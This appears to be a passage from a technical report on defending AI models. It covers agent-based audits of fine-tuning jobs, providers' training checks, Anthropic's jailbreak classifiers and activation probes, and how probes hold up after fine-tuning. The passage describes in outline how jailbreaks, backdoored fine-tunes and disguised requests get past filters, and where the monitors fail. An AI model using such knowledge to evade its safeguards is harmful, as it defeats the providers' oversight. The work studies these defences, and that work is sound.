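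Once training ends, the provider can send the tuned model a fixed set of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. This is a natural way to check whether tuning has accidentally stopped the model from refusing such requests. It works less well on a model that someone has trained to misbehave only under particular conditions, because a standard test is unlikely to reproduce those conditions.

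The count also needs a baseline, since the original model may answer a few harmful requests too. Suppose that the original gives harmful answers to 3% of 330 requests and the tuned model to 6%. Treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.03 × 0.97/330 + 0.06 × 0.94/330) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

The measured difference of 3 points is less than two standard errors, so a doubling of the harmful rate is hard to distinguish from chance in a test of this size. Testing more requests would make such a difference easier to detect, but would cost more.

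### An agent that audits the whole job

Egler and colleagues combined these checks by giving them as tools to an AI agent, a language model that takes a series of actions, choosing each one based on earlier results. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 without extra training.

1. The provider trains the customer's model but does not release it. The agent gets access to the training file, the tuned model and the original model.
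2. The agent reads training examples one at a time, and can request a summary of the whole file.
3. It sends the same questions to both models and compares the answers. It can also run HEx-PHI, the benchmark of harmful requests mentioned earlier, either in its standard form or adapted to patterns in the training data.
4. It can write and run short programs, for instance to convert text from one format to another.
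5. When it has enough evidence, it writes a report and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Scores of 0–2 mean minimal risk, and scores of 9–10 mean severe and systematic safety failures.

The agent may use its tools in any order and any number of times. The provider then chooses a threshold *T* and flags every job with a score *s* ≥ *T*. A lower threshold flags more adversarial jobs but also more benign ones.

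The test set contained eight adversarial models and five benign ones, all tuned from OpenAI's models. The researchers reproduced the adversarial tuning jobs from published work and confirmed that each resulting model would give harmful answers. They deliberately included difficult benign jobs. One used text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, another used descriptions of how proteins contribute to disease, and a third taught insecure code for educational purposes. The other two used HelpSteer and Alpaca, datasets of everyday instructions that had weakened refusals in earlier experiments.

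For each combination of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 adversarial audits and 100 benign ones. The table shows the share of adversarial audits the agent caught with the threshold set to allow a given false positive rate. The last column shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial audit scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

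| Tools available to the agent | Caught at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
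| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these plus running programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Comparing the two models was almost useless when the agent could not see the training data, because it had no basis for choosing its questions. The agent did much better with the data alone. The adapted benchmark also helped, because the agent could use what it had read in the data to test the model under the conditions in which the model misbehaved.

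With every tool available, the agent achieved a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. At that setting, it caught each of the eight adversarial models at least once. It did worst on a job whose training data contained almost no hint of the job's purpose.

But more tools did not always help. With no false positives allowed, the agent caught 45.3% of adversarial jobs using a smaller set of tools and only 6.2% using the full set. The extra tools raised the scores of adversarial jobs, but they also helped the agent find small weaknesses in benign models, and some of those models also received high scores.

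### How much the 1% figure can bear

Each set of tools had 100 benign audits, so a false positive rate of 1% is a single audit. The full set of tools reached that rate at a threshold of 9, where it detected 56.2% of the adversarial audits (90 of 160). With zero false positives, it detected 6.2% (10 of 160). If the scores were whole numbers, about 80 adversarial audits and one benign audit scored exactly 9. If that benign audit had scored 8 instead, the full set would have detected 56.2% with no false positives.

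The results in the last two rows of the table are similarly fragile. At a 1% false positive rate, detection is 4.2% when the agent can't run programs and 56.2% when it can, but most of this apparent gain seems to come from how one or two benign audits happened to score. At a 5% false positive rate, the two sets of tools have nearly equal detection rates, 59.5% and 60.1%, and their AUROC is identical. Running programs probably helps with some jobs.

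One false positive in 100 independent trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, at 95% confidence. That range is too narrow because the 100 audits covered only five models. Repeating an audit 20 times shows how consistently the agent scores one job, but gives little evidence of how it would score the thousands of other jobs that customers submit. The researchers also set the threshold using the same audits they report results on, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is. But they chose benign jobs that were harder than usual, so the rate on ordinary jobs could be lower.

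What should count as a false positive is also somewhat unclear. The agent gave the protein job high scores because it mistook the data for false medical information. The Kashmiri model, by contrast, did sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful or coherent. The researchers labelled jobs by their intent, while the agent mostly measured their effect. A provider looking for malicious customers would call the Kashmiri flag an error, but one trying to keep weakened models out of service might find it useful, and could offer the customer a repair instead of treating the job as an attack.

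Auditing the same job several times makes the score less dependent on one unlucky investigation. In a second version of the system, ten agents audit a job separately, and another agent reads their reports, investigates further and gives the final score. When the agents could only read the training data and question both models, this version caught 49.4% of adversarial audits with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 50.7%, compared with 20.3% for the single agent. Repeating audits seems more promising than adding tools, though the test still used only five benign models.

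Cost is not a serious obstacle. A single audit with those two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, whereas the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Eleven audits would cost about $11, or 9% of the price of the job, plus the cost of the final agent's extra reading. Audits with more tools cost more.

The results also depend on which model does the audit. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%, slightly less than Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are now old, so a current one might do better. But Egler and colleagues tested mostly known types of attack, and a malicious customer who expects an audit can design the fine-tuning job to mislead the auditor. The researchers' own attempts to distract the auditor failed, though they warn that a more sophisticated adversary might succeed.

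### When most flags are wrong

Suppose that a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are adversarial, and that the agent performs exactly as reported. It will catch about 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 honest jobs. In general, if *b* is the adversarial share of jobs, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

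With *b* = 0.001, *t* = 0.562 and *f* = 0.01, 5.3% of flags would be right. If the actual false positive rate were 5.4%, only about 1% would be right. The result also depends heavily on *b*, the share of jobs that are adversarial, which a provider can only guess. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were adversarial, about 36% of the flags would be right.

For half the flags to be right in the original example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056%, or one honest job in 1,800. A provider would need about 5,300 independent honest jobs without a false flag to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

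So blocking every flagged job automatically would be hard to defend, because about 100 honest customers would lose their models to stop 6 of the 10 malicious ones. A rejected attacker might also try again. If they could open new accounts and each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 82% of the time. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because the agent would consistently catch some kinds of job and miss others.

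A flag is more useful as a reason to look again. Human review is the most accurate response, and the agent's report makes it easier because it often identifies the suspicious pattern for the reviewer to check. If each review took two hours, the 106 or so flagged jobs would need about 210 hours of work, which a large provider can afford. But honest customers have to wait for a decision, and a stranger may read their confidential material, which a hospital or a law firm might not accept.

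A provider could instead delay release while it runs more audits or asks the customer to explain the job. Most honest customers can do so, but a malicious one can invent a plausible story. A delay is only worth imposing if the provider uses the time to learn something, because waiting is a minor inconvenience to an attacker and could do more harm to an honest company with a product launch next week.

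Closer monitoring is the gentlest option. The provider releases the model, applies stricter filters and watches the account more carefully. Honest customers may notice nothing, unless they work in a sensitive area and the stricter filters block their work. But a harmful model may be in service, with the filters as the main protection.

A provider can combine these responses according to the strength of the evidence, for example by monitoring jobs that score 7 or 8 and having a person review those that score 9 or 10 before release. It should still be reluctant to block a job on a score of 10 alone. In the test with every tool, none of the 100 benign audits scored 10, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, which would mean blocking 300 of every 10,000 honest jobs.

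### What providers check now

OpenAI and Microsoft both document checks before and after training. OpenAI has screened training files since at least August 2023, when its *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* described passing them through its moderation tool and a second system that used GPT-4. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes automated screening of both the training and test sets for customers who can still use its platform. The screening begins when the customer starts a job, and a file that has passed can be reused without delay.

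After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content and advice on illegal acts. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, each category has its own pass threshold. If too many test answers in any category fail, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations. If a customer pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job, OpenAI screens the partly trained model for safety before the customer can use it.

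Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4-era models, describes a similar procedure, which first checks the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and looks for the same kinds of content. None of the four categories obviously covers fraud or malicious software. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and they pay nothing for a job that fails either check. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a paused job in Foundry produces a usable model only after safety evaluations.

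Microsoft keeps only the final verdict from the evaluation and does not store training data as part of the process. This protects the customer's privacy, but a human reviewer would have little to examine if the customer appealed.

Other providers promise less. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an evaluation after tuning that runs only if customers request it in the job's settings. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to monitor customers' data and activity, by automated or manual review, but do not require it to. The company can suspend access immediately if it suspects a security risk or a breach of its rules. However, customers can download certain open models that they have tuned, and suspending an account does not affect copies they already have.

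None of this documentation includes detection or error rates. In the auditing study, Egler and colleagues trained all eight adversarial models through OpenAI's API despite its existing defences, which is one piece of evidence about how well the checks work. It doesn't show how many cruder fine-tuning jobs those defences stopped.

Customer complaints suggest that the checks can block legitimate training jobs, but they are unverified and come from people with a reason to complain, so they can't show how often this happens. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation that had Microsoft's permission to modify its content filters but could not train a classifier, because the training check rejected its data for violence. The classifier needed the flagged examples. Microsoft's training checks ignore custom filter settings, so permission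 to modify the filters did not exempt the data from the check.

In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that a file had failed for several newer models, although it had worked for GPT-3.5 and the public moderation tool flagged none of its examples, even at a very strict setting. In its error message, OpenAI attributed the failure to either "too many examples" that broke its policies or an attempt to produce disallowed outputs. This suggests that the company's internal screening goes beyond the public tool. Such screening is sensible given how little that tool caught in the auditing study, but it leaves customers unable to check a file in advance.

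Results can also change without any change to the data. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated a job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying rejected jobs. *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* includes a log of a job that finished training after about 47 minutes but failed because a safety test kept hitting an internal error.

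Free reruns reduce the financial loss but don't make up for the lost time. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, another forum user, thomas11, objected that OpenAI had blocked a $500 job for harassment, although the data only taught a specialised computer language. thomas11 later learned from OpenAI's support system that there had been no charge, but by then had spent a week trying to rerun the job, which was stuck at file validation.

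Clearer error messages would help such customers, but they would also help an attacker revise a file until it passed. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that the company had at first kept its messages vague to prevent abuse and was working to make them more specific, and offered to identify the offending examples privately. That is a reasonable compromise for a known customer, though it takes staff time for every disputed job.

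## Building an output filter that resists jailbreaks

Checks before release miss many harmful fine-tuning jobs, so a provider also needs an output filter once a customised model is in service. Anthropic introduced the best-documented design, Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025 and replaced it in January 2026 with a version that uses much less compute.

Both versions target universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need reliable answers to many questions in a row, so a trick that extracts one answer is far less dangerous than one that works nearly every time.

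### From written rules to a trained classifier

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language for what the filter should block and allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one for chemical weapons, which blocks subjects such as obtaining restricted chemicals and allows high-school chemistry, lists of common medications and many unrelated topics. Training data based on the allowed topics improved robustness by over 40%, probably because it taught the classifiers more exactly where the boundary lies between allowed and blocked content.

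Anthropic turns the rules into a filter as follows.

1. A version of Claude without refusal training writes questions for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples and disguise them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms.
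3. They add a large pool of ordinary questions and answers, labelled harmless, to reduce false positives.
4. They fine-tune one language model on the inputs and another on the outputs, which gives an input filter and an output filter.

When the rules change, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new data instead of collecting and labelling examples by hand. But the filter covers only what the rules describe, so the chemical-weapons classifiers would let through a plan for a bank robbery.

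Users expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it, so the output filter has to judge unfinished text. After each token *t*, it produces a logit *z*_t, a score that can take any value. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts this into a probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. During training, the filter's prediction at token *t* is

*p*_t = (1 − *ω*) σ(*z*_t) + *ω* max_{*s* ≤ *t*} σ(*z*_s).

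The weight *ω* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. At first, every token contributes to learning, which keeps training stable. Later, only the highest score so far counts. This matches the filter in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

A filter of this kind can stop an answer only after the user has read something dangerous. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues cut off each blocked answer at the token where the filter would have intervened. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, and in 1.17% it acted only after harmful information had appeared.

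### The results of January 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to jailbreak it, of whom about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Most of the highest-scoring reports owed their scores more to weaknesses in the grading than to defeating the filter.

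However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it. An improved version with similar rules refused about 1.74%.

The better-known figures come from an automated test of classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The classifiers blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, whereas the model's own refusals blocked 14%. With the classifiers, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and running the system took 23.7% more compute.

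The classifiers made far more mistakes on difficult chemistry than they did on average. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A customer such as the poison-information line would send difficult chemistry questions far more often than the average user. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem was that small models weren't capable enough at chemistry. But larger classifiers are more expensive to run on every conversation, and much of the later work was aimed at avoiding that expense.

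### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in using two separate filters. In further testing, testers got past both by disguising the request and having the model word its answer so that it looked harmless on its own.

Such disguises also make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions in ordinary use, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. An attacker gets worse help as a result, but the gap between the two disguises suggests that a patient attacker could find one that weakens the model less.

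Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the model's output together with the input that led to it. It first evaluates the request alone, then re-evaluates the conversation after each batch of tokens the model writes. In the earlier sedative example, the question can show whether the dose is for a horse or a person even if the answer doesn't.

The developers didn't need a new training method, because their existing input classifiers worked well as exchange classifiers. The cost rose by 50% because a larger model now had to read every answer as well as every question.

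For the human tests, Cunningham and colleagues defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the relevant detail an unguarded model provides. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older two-filter design over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. Four of the attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and testers estimated that these took 27 hours on average. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours.

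### Screening everything cheaply

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a classifier that uses a lot of compute on all of them is wasteful. A cascade screens all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage, because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of exchanges is escalated, the average cost is

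*C* = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In Anthropic's cascade, the first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second-stage model, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. With *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = 3, the total is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. Sending everything to the second-stage model would take 3, or about 2.3 times as much compute. The first stage accounts for 1/1.3, or 77%, of the cascade's total.

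The cascade's measured compute use was 5.4 times lower than the single exchange classifier's, a larger saving than the simple arithmetic suggests. However, a factor of 3 came from a newer and better-optimised second-stage model. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the arithmetic suggests.

A cascade can't catch anything its first stage lets through. If the first stage escalates 99% of harmful exchanges and the second recognises 95% of those, the system catches about 94% overall. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test data.

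In the human test, the cascade did about as well as the single exchange classifier, with 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. No tester in the bounty programme found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The first stage offers the most room for further reductions. Cutting its contribution to nearly zero would lower the total from 1.3 to about 0.3, while halving the share of escalated traffic would lower it only to 1.15.

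### How a probe works

As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations instead of the text. The model already computes them to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemma 3 27B, for which a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

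The basic probe is a weighted sum:

*p*_t = σ(*z*_t), where *z*_t = *W*ᵀ*ψ*_t + *b*.

Here *ψ*_t is the list of activations at token *t*, joined across all layers. *W* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant, both learned from labelled exchanges. *p*_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given everything up to token *t*.

One odd word can produce a high score in a harmless text, and a single high score is enough to interrupt an answer. Anthropic therefore averages the logits over the last *M* tokens during training:

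*z̄*_t = (1/*M*) Σ_{*k*=0}^{*M*−1} *z*_{t−k}.

A window of about 16 tokens worked best. Much shorter windows left the probe vulnerable to isolated spikes, and much longer ones also made it worse. The deployed probe instead uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens.

Training raises a harder problem, because each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose that two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment, and only one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would treat that paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push the probe towards a score of 50% for it. The developers avoid this with a weighted loss:

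*L* = Σ_{*t*=*M*}^{*T*} *w*_t × *ℓ*(*y*, σ(*z̄*_t)), with *w*_t = exp(*z̄*_t/*τ*) / Σ_{*s*=*M*}^{*T*} exp(*z̄*_s/*τ*).

*T* is the number of tokens in the exchange, and *y* is 1 if the exchange is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The error at one token is *ℓ*(*y*, *p*) = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*), which is large when the probe gives the correct label a probability near 0. The weights *w*_t add up to 1, and the temperature *τ* controls how much of the weight goes to the tokens with the highest scores. Anthropic used *τ* = 1.

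Suppose an exchange has only two scored positions, with *z̄* equal to −4 at the harmless opening and 2 at a later passage. Their weights in the loss are about 0.2% and 99.8%. If the exchange is harmful, the low score at the opening adds almost nothing to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all the weight falls on the later passage, which the probe wrongly scored as suspicious. The loss therefore penalises false alarms heavily but barely penalises low scores before any harm appears.

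Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they had not used in training. When the probe used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than for the cascade's first-stage model and almost as low as for its second-stage model. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and the probe did best with both. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which is a disadvantage for customers in research.

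The probe and the text classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining the probe with the second-stage model worked better than combining two text classifiers. The developers chose the exact mixture on the same data they used to report the result, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but an equal mixture did nearly as well.

### The 2026 system

The finished system puts these parts together to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5.

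1. A probe scores every exchange while the model writes.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. Otherwise the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two logits:

 *z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier.

4. If the final score exceeds the blocking threshold, the system stops the answer.

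For example, if the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. This corresponds to a 44% chance of harm, compared with 88% from the probe alone.

The formula for compute explains most of the saving. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total is roughly 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, about 8 times less than the earlier cascade's 1.3. Cunningham and colleagues measured a reduction of about the same size.

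The table compares four systems. Compute is relative to the two-filter design, which the researchers rebuilt for the comparison.

| System | Model it protected | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
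| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and well supported. If the rebuilt two-filter design needed about as much extra compute as the 2025 original, the new system would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

The new system refuses about a third fewer requests than Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the old design, 0.05% compared with 0.073%. The reduction looks larger in their paper because they compare the new rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The new system also refuses more requests than the cascade it replaced, which refused roughly 0.036%. All of these figures are flag rates, not false positive rates.

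### How much the human tests can show

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the 2026 system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. That is a good result, given that testers could earn up to $35,000.

But these counts are too small to rank the four systems reliably. One discovery in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, at 95% confidence, which includes the old design's rate of 0.0187. If the old and new systems were equally easy to break, their 14 discoveries would split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time. This calculation understates the uncertainty, because it treats queries as independent, when one tester may send thousands of variations on a single idea.

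Anthropic also changed the tests for the two later systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their marking schemes, and paid more for attacks that answered every question and less for those that answered only some. The sample questions should have made testers more effective. The new payments gave them less reason to report a partial success, which could still count as a high-risk vulnerability. The four systems also protected three different models, but the researchers doubt that this matters much, since earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

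All the target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These are easier to filter than many topics because few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with such weapons. Fraud and hacking are harder to filter, since the same answer often serves honest and dishonest users. The study is also Anthropic's assessment of its own product. The outside experts' success against the cascade shows that a clean result in a bounty programme doesn't mean nobody can break the system. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how those experts fared against the final version.

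### Probes at other developers

Two other companies have tested probes on hacking requests, and their results support the general approach while revealing some of its weaknesses.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied probes that read only the user's input. The simplest probe, which averaged its score over the whole text, missed 99% of attacks placed within very long documents, because a few harmful sentences hardly affect an average over several hundred thousand tokens. A probe that took the highest point of a moving average missed only 1.7%, but it wrongly flagged 13.6% of long harmless inputs. The researchers had trained that probe on whole-text averages, without the weighted loss used in Anthropic's 2026 system, so the figure doesn't show how that system would perform. Their preferred design learns which tokens to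 emphasise within each short window. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the long harmless inputs.

Google's cascade instead accepts inputs with very low probe scores, blocks those with very high ones, and uses a language model only for the uncertain cases in between. Its overall error was slightly lower than that of using Gemini 2.5 Flash on every input, although the margins of error overlap, and it cost about one fiftieth as much. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

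Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, but they remain weak against attackers who adapt. When another model rewrote harmful requests to disguise them, the preferred probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, missed 21%.

The newest evidence comes from Reflection AI, which develops the large model Beam. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that updates its memory of the conversation at each token. They also labelled individual passages instead of whole conversations. These labels directly address the labelling problem that Anthropic's weighted loss works around, and they train the probe to distinguish a harmful request from the harmless refusal that follows it.

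The researchers set the probe and a general-purpose language model, Kimi K3, to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. At that setting, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3. The probe falsely flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

Text classifiers did better than the probe on short, isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. At a stricter setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% but wrongly flagged only 0.13%. This supports Anthropic's choice to have a text classifier check what the probe flags.

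Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had carried out against Beam. When they counted attacks that the probe would have flagged by the end of the answer as blocked, the attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker never faced the probe, so it couldn't adapt to it. Even so, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test.

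They also found that running a probe slows the model. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's four processors, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but the provider then has to pay for a fifth processor.

### Checking before or after the answer

A May 2026 survey appears to contradict Anthropic's emphasis on outputs. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested five defences against 13 kinds of jailbreak and concluded that "pre-filter works best", where a pre-filter checks the input before the model answers. They say that fixing an answer after the model has produced it is slow and liable to distort it.

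The researchers measured how far each defence reduced the attack success rate. Averaged over the 13 attacks, their best input check reduced it by 88% on Mistral-7B and 92% on Llama-3-8B. Llama Guard, a guard model (a language model trained to label text as allowed or disallowed), reduced it by 69% and 58% when used to check inputs. Aligner, the only defence they tested that acts after the model has answered, reduced it by 45% and 39%. It also added about 30 seconds to each request, compared with 3 seconds for the best input check.

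Aligner uses another model to rewrite the answer, which explains both the delay and the distortion. The survey didn't test any classifier that blocks harmful answers, so we can infer little from this about output filters like Anthropic's.

The input check that performed best in the survey reads the model's internal states, much as a probe does. This seems to have mattered more than checking the input before the model answers, because Llama Guard does that too, yet it did worse on both models than a defence that retrains the model and checks nothing. The survey's strongest result is therefore evidence for probes, which Anthropic also uses.

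Sharma and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2025, on a sample of the queries from their human test. With only the model's own refusals as a defence, about 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding an input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding an output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. The input filter therefore accounted for most of the reduction, which is consistent with the survey, and the output filter stopped about three quarters of the remaining successful attacks. They didn't report a result for the output filter alone.

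The two sides agree more than they appear to. Xu and colleagues recommend combining defences, and an exchange classifier already begins by checking the input. They disagree about whether to keep checking once the model has started to answer. On this question, Anthropic's evidence is more relevant because it comes from filters that companies run on large models, whereas the survey used two small open-weight ones. The survey's results also show why an early check isn't enough. Against an attack that unfolds over several turns, its best input check achieved a reduction of only 32% on Mistral-7B and 46% on Llama-3-8B.

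Neither study tested customised models, for which checking the answer is probably more important. An input filter recognises dangerous requests, but a customer can train a model to give harmful answers to questions that look innocent. The harm then first appears in the answer. A probe may detect it there too, but the probe depends on the activations of one model, and fine-tuning can change those.

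## Keeping the filter effective on a fine-tuned model

A provider that has built an output filter for its standard model will want to reuse it on every customer's fine-tuned version. How well this works depends on whether the filter reads text or activations. Fine-tuning does not change a text classifier, but the tuned model may write about new subjects or in new formats or languages. If the filter is a probe, fine-tuning may shift the activations it reads.

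Most of the measurements concern probes. Duan's claim that text filters are easier to reuse across models is plausible, but *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested only probes. The risk for text classifiers is inferred from results on standard models. For example, Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers raised far more false alarms on graduate-level chemistry than on easier questions. A model tuned for a chemicals supplier would receive more graduate-level questions, so false alarms would probably rise even with the same classifier. A classifier trained mostly on English prose might also miss harmful content in Kashmiri or in a compact data format.

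### How far fine-tuning moves a probe

Duan trained probes on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then changed the models in up to 12 ways and tested the same probes again. Separate probes targeted harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and dangerous requests among harmless ones that resemble them. The table shows the effect on AUROC, which measures how well a probe's scores separate the items it should flag from the rest.

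| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Cases losing 0.05 or more | Cases ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, barely affected the probes. LoRA fine-tuning often did affect them, even though the training data was ordinary and nobody was trying to evade the probes. Duan's counts imply that the performance of the probe for harmful requests fell by 0.05 or more in about half of the fine-tuned cases. With that probe's false positive rate held at 1%, the median loss in detection across fine-tuned and quantised models was 10 percentage points.

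These probes read the user's prompt. In a smaller test of 12 cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. Twelve cases is not many, but the result is worrying for output filters, which also read the response.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which had not yet had chat training, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples. The direction in activation space that separates unsafe from safe requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the benchmark that supplied the probes' training data, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent one.

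The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words. Duan also trained one of four kinds of probe on XSTest, and it was the most stable, with only 8% of cases losing 0.05 or more. Tsatsos also chose the layers where the probes worked best, while Duan tested six fixed layers, including some that a provider might never use. Stability therefore seems to depend on what a probe detects and which layer it uses, so a provider has to measure the stability of its own probe.

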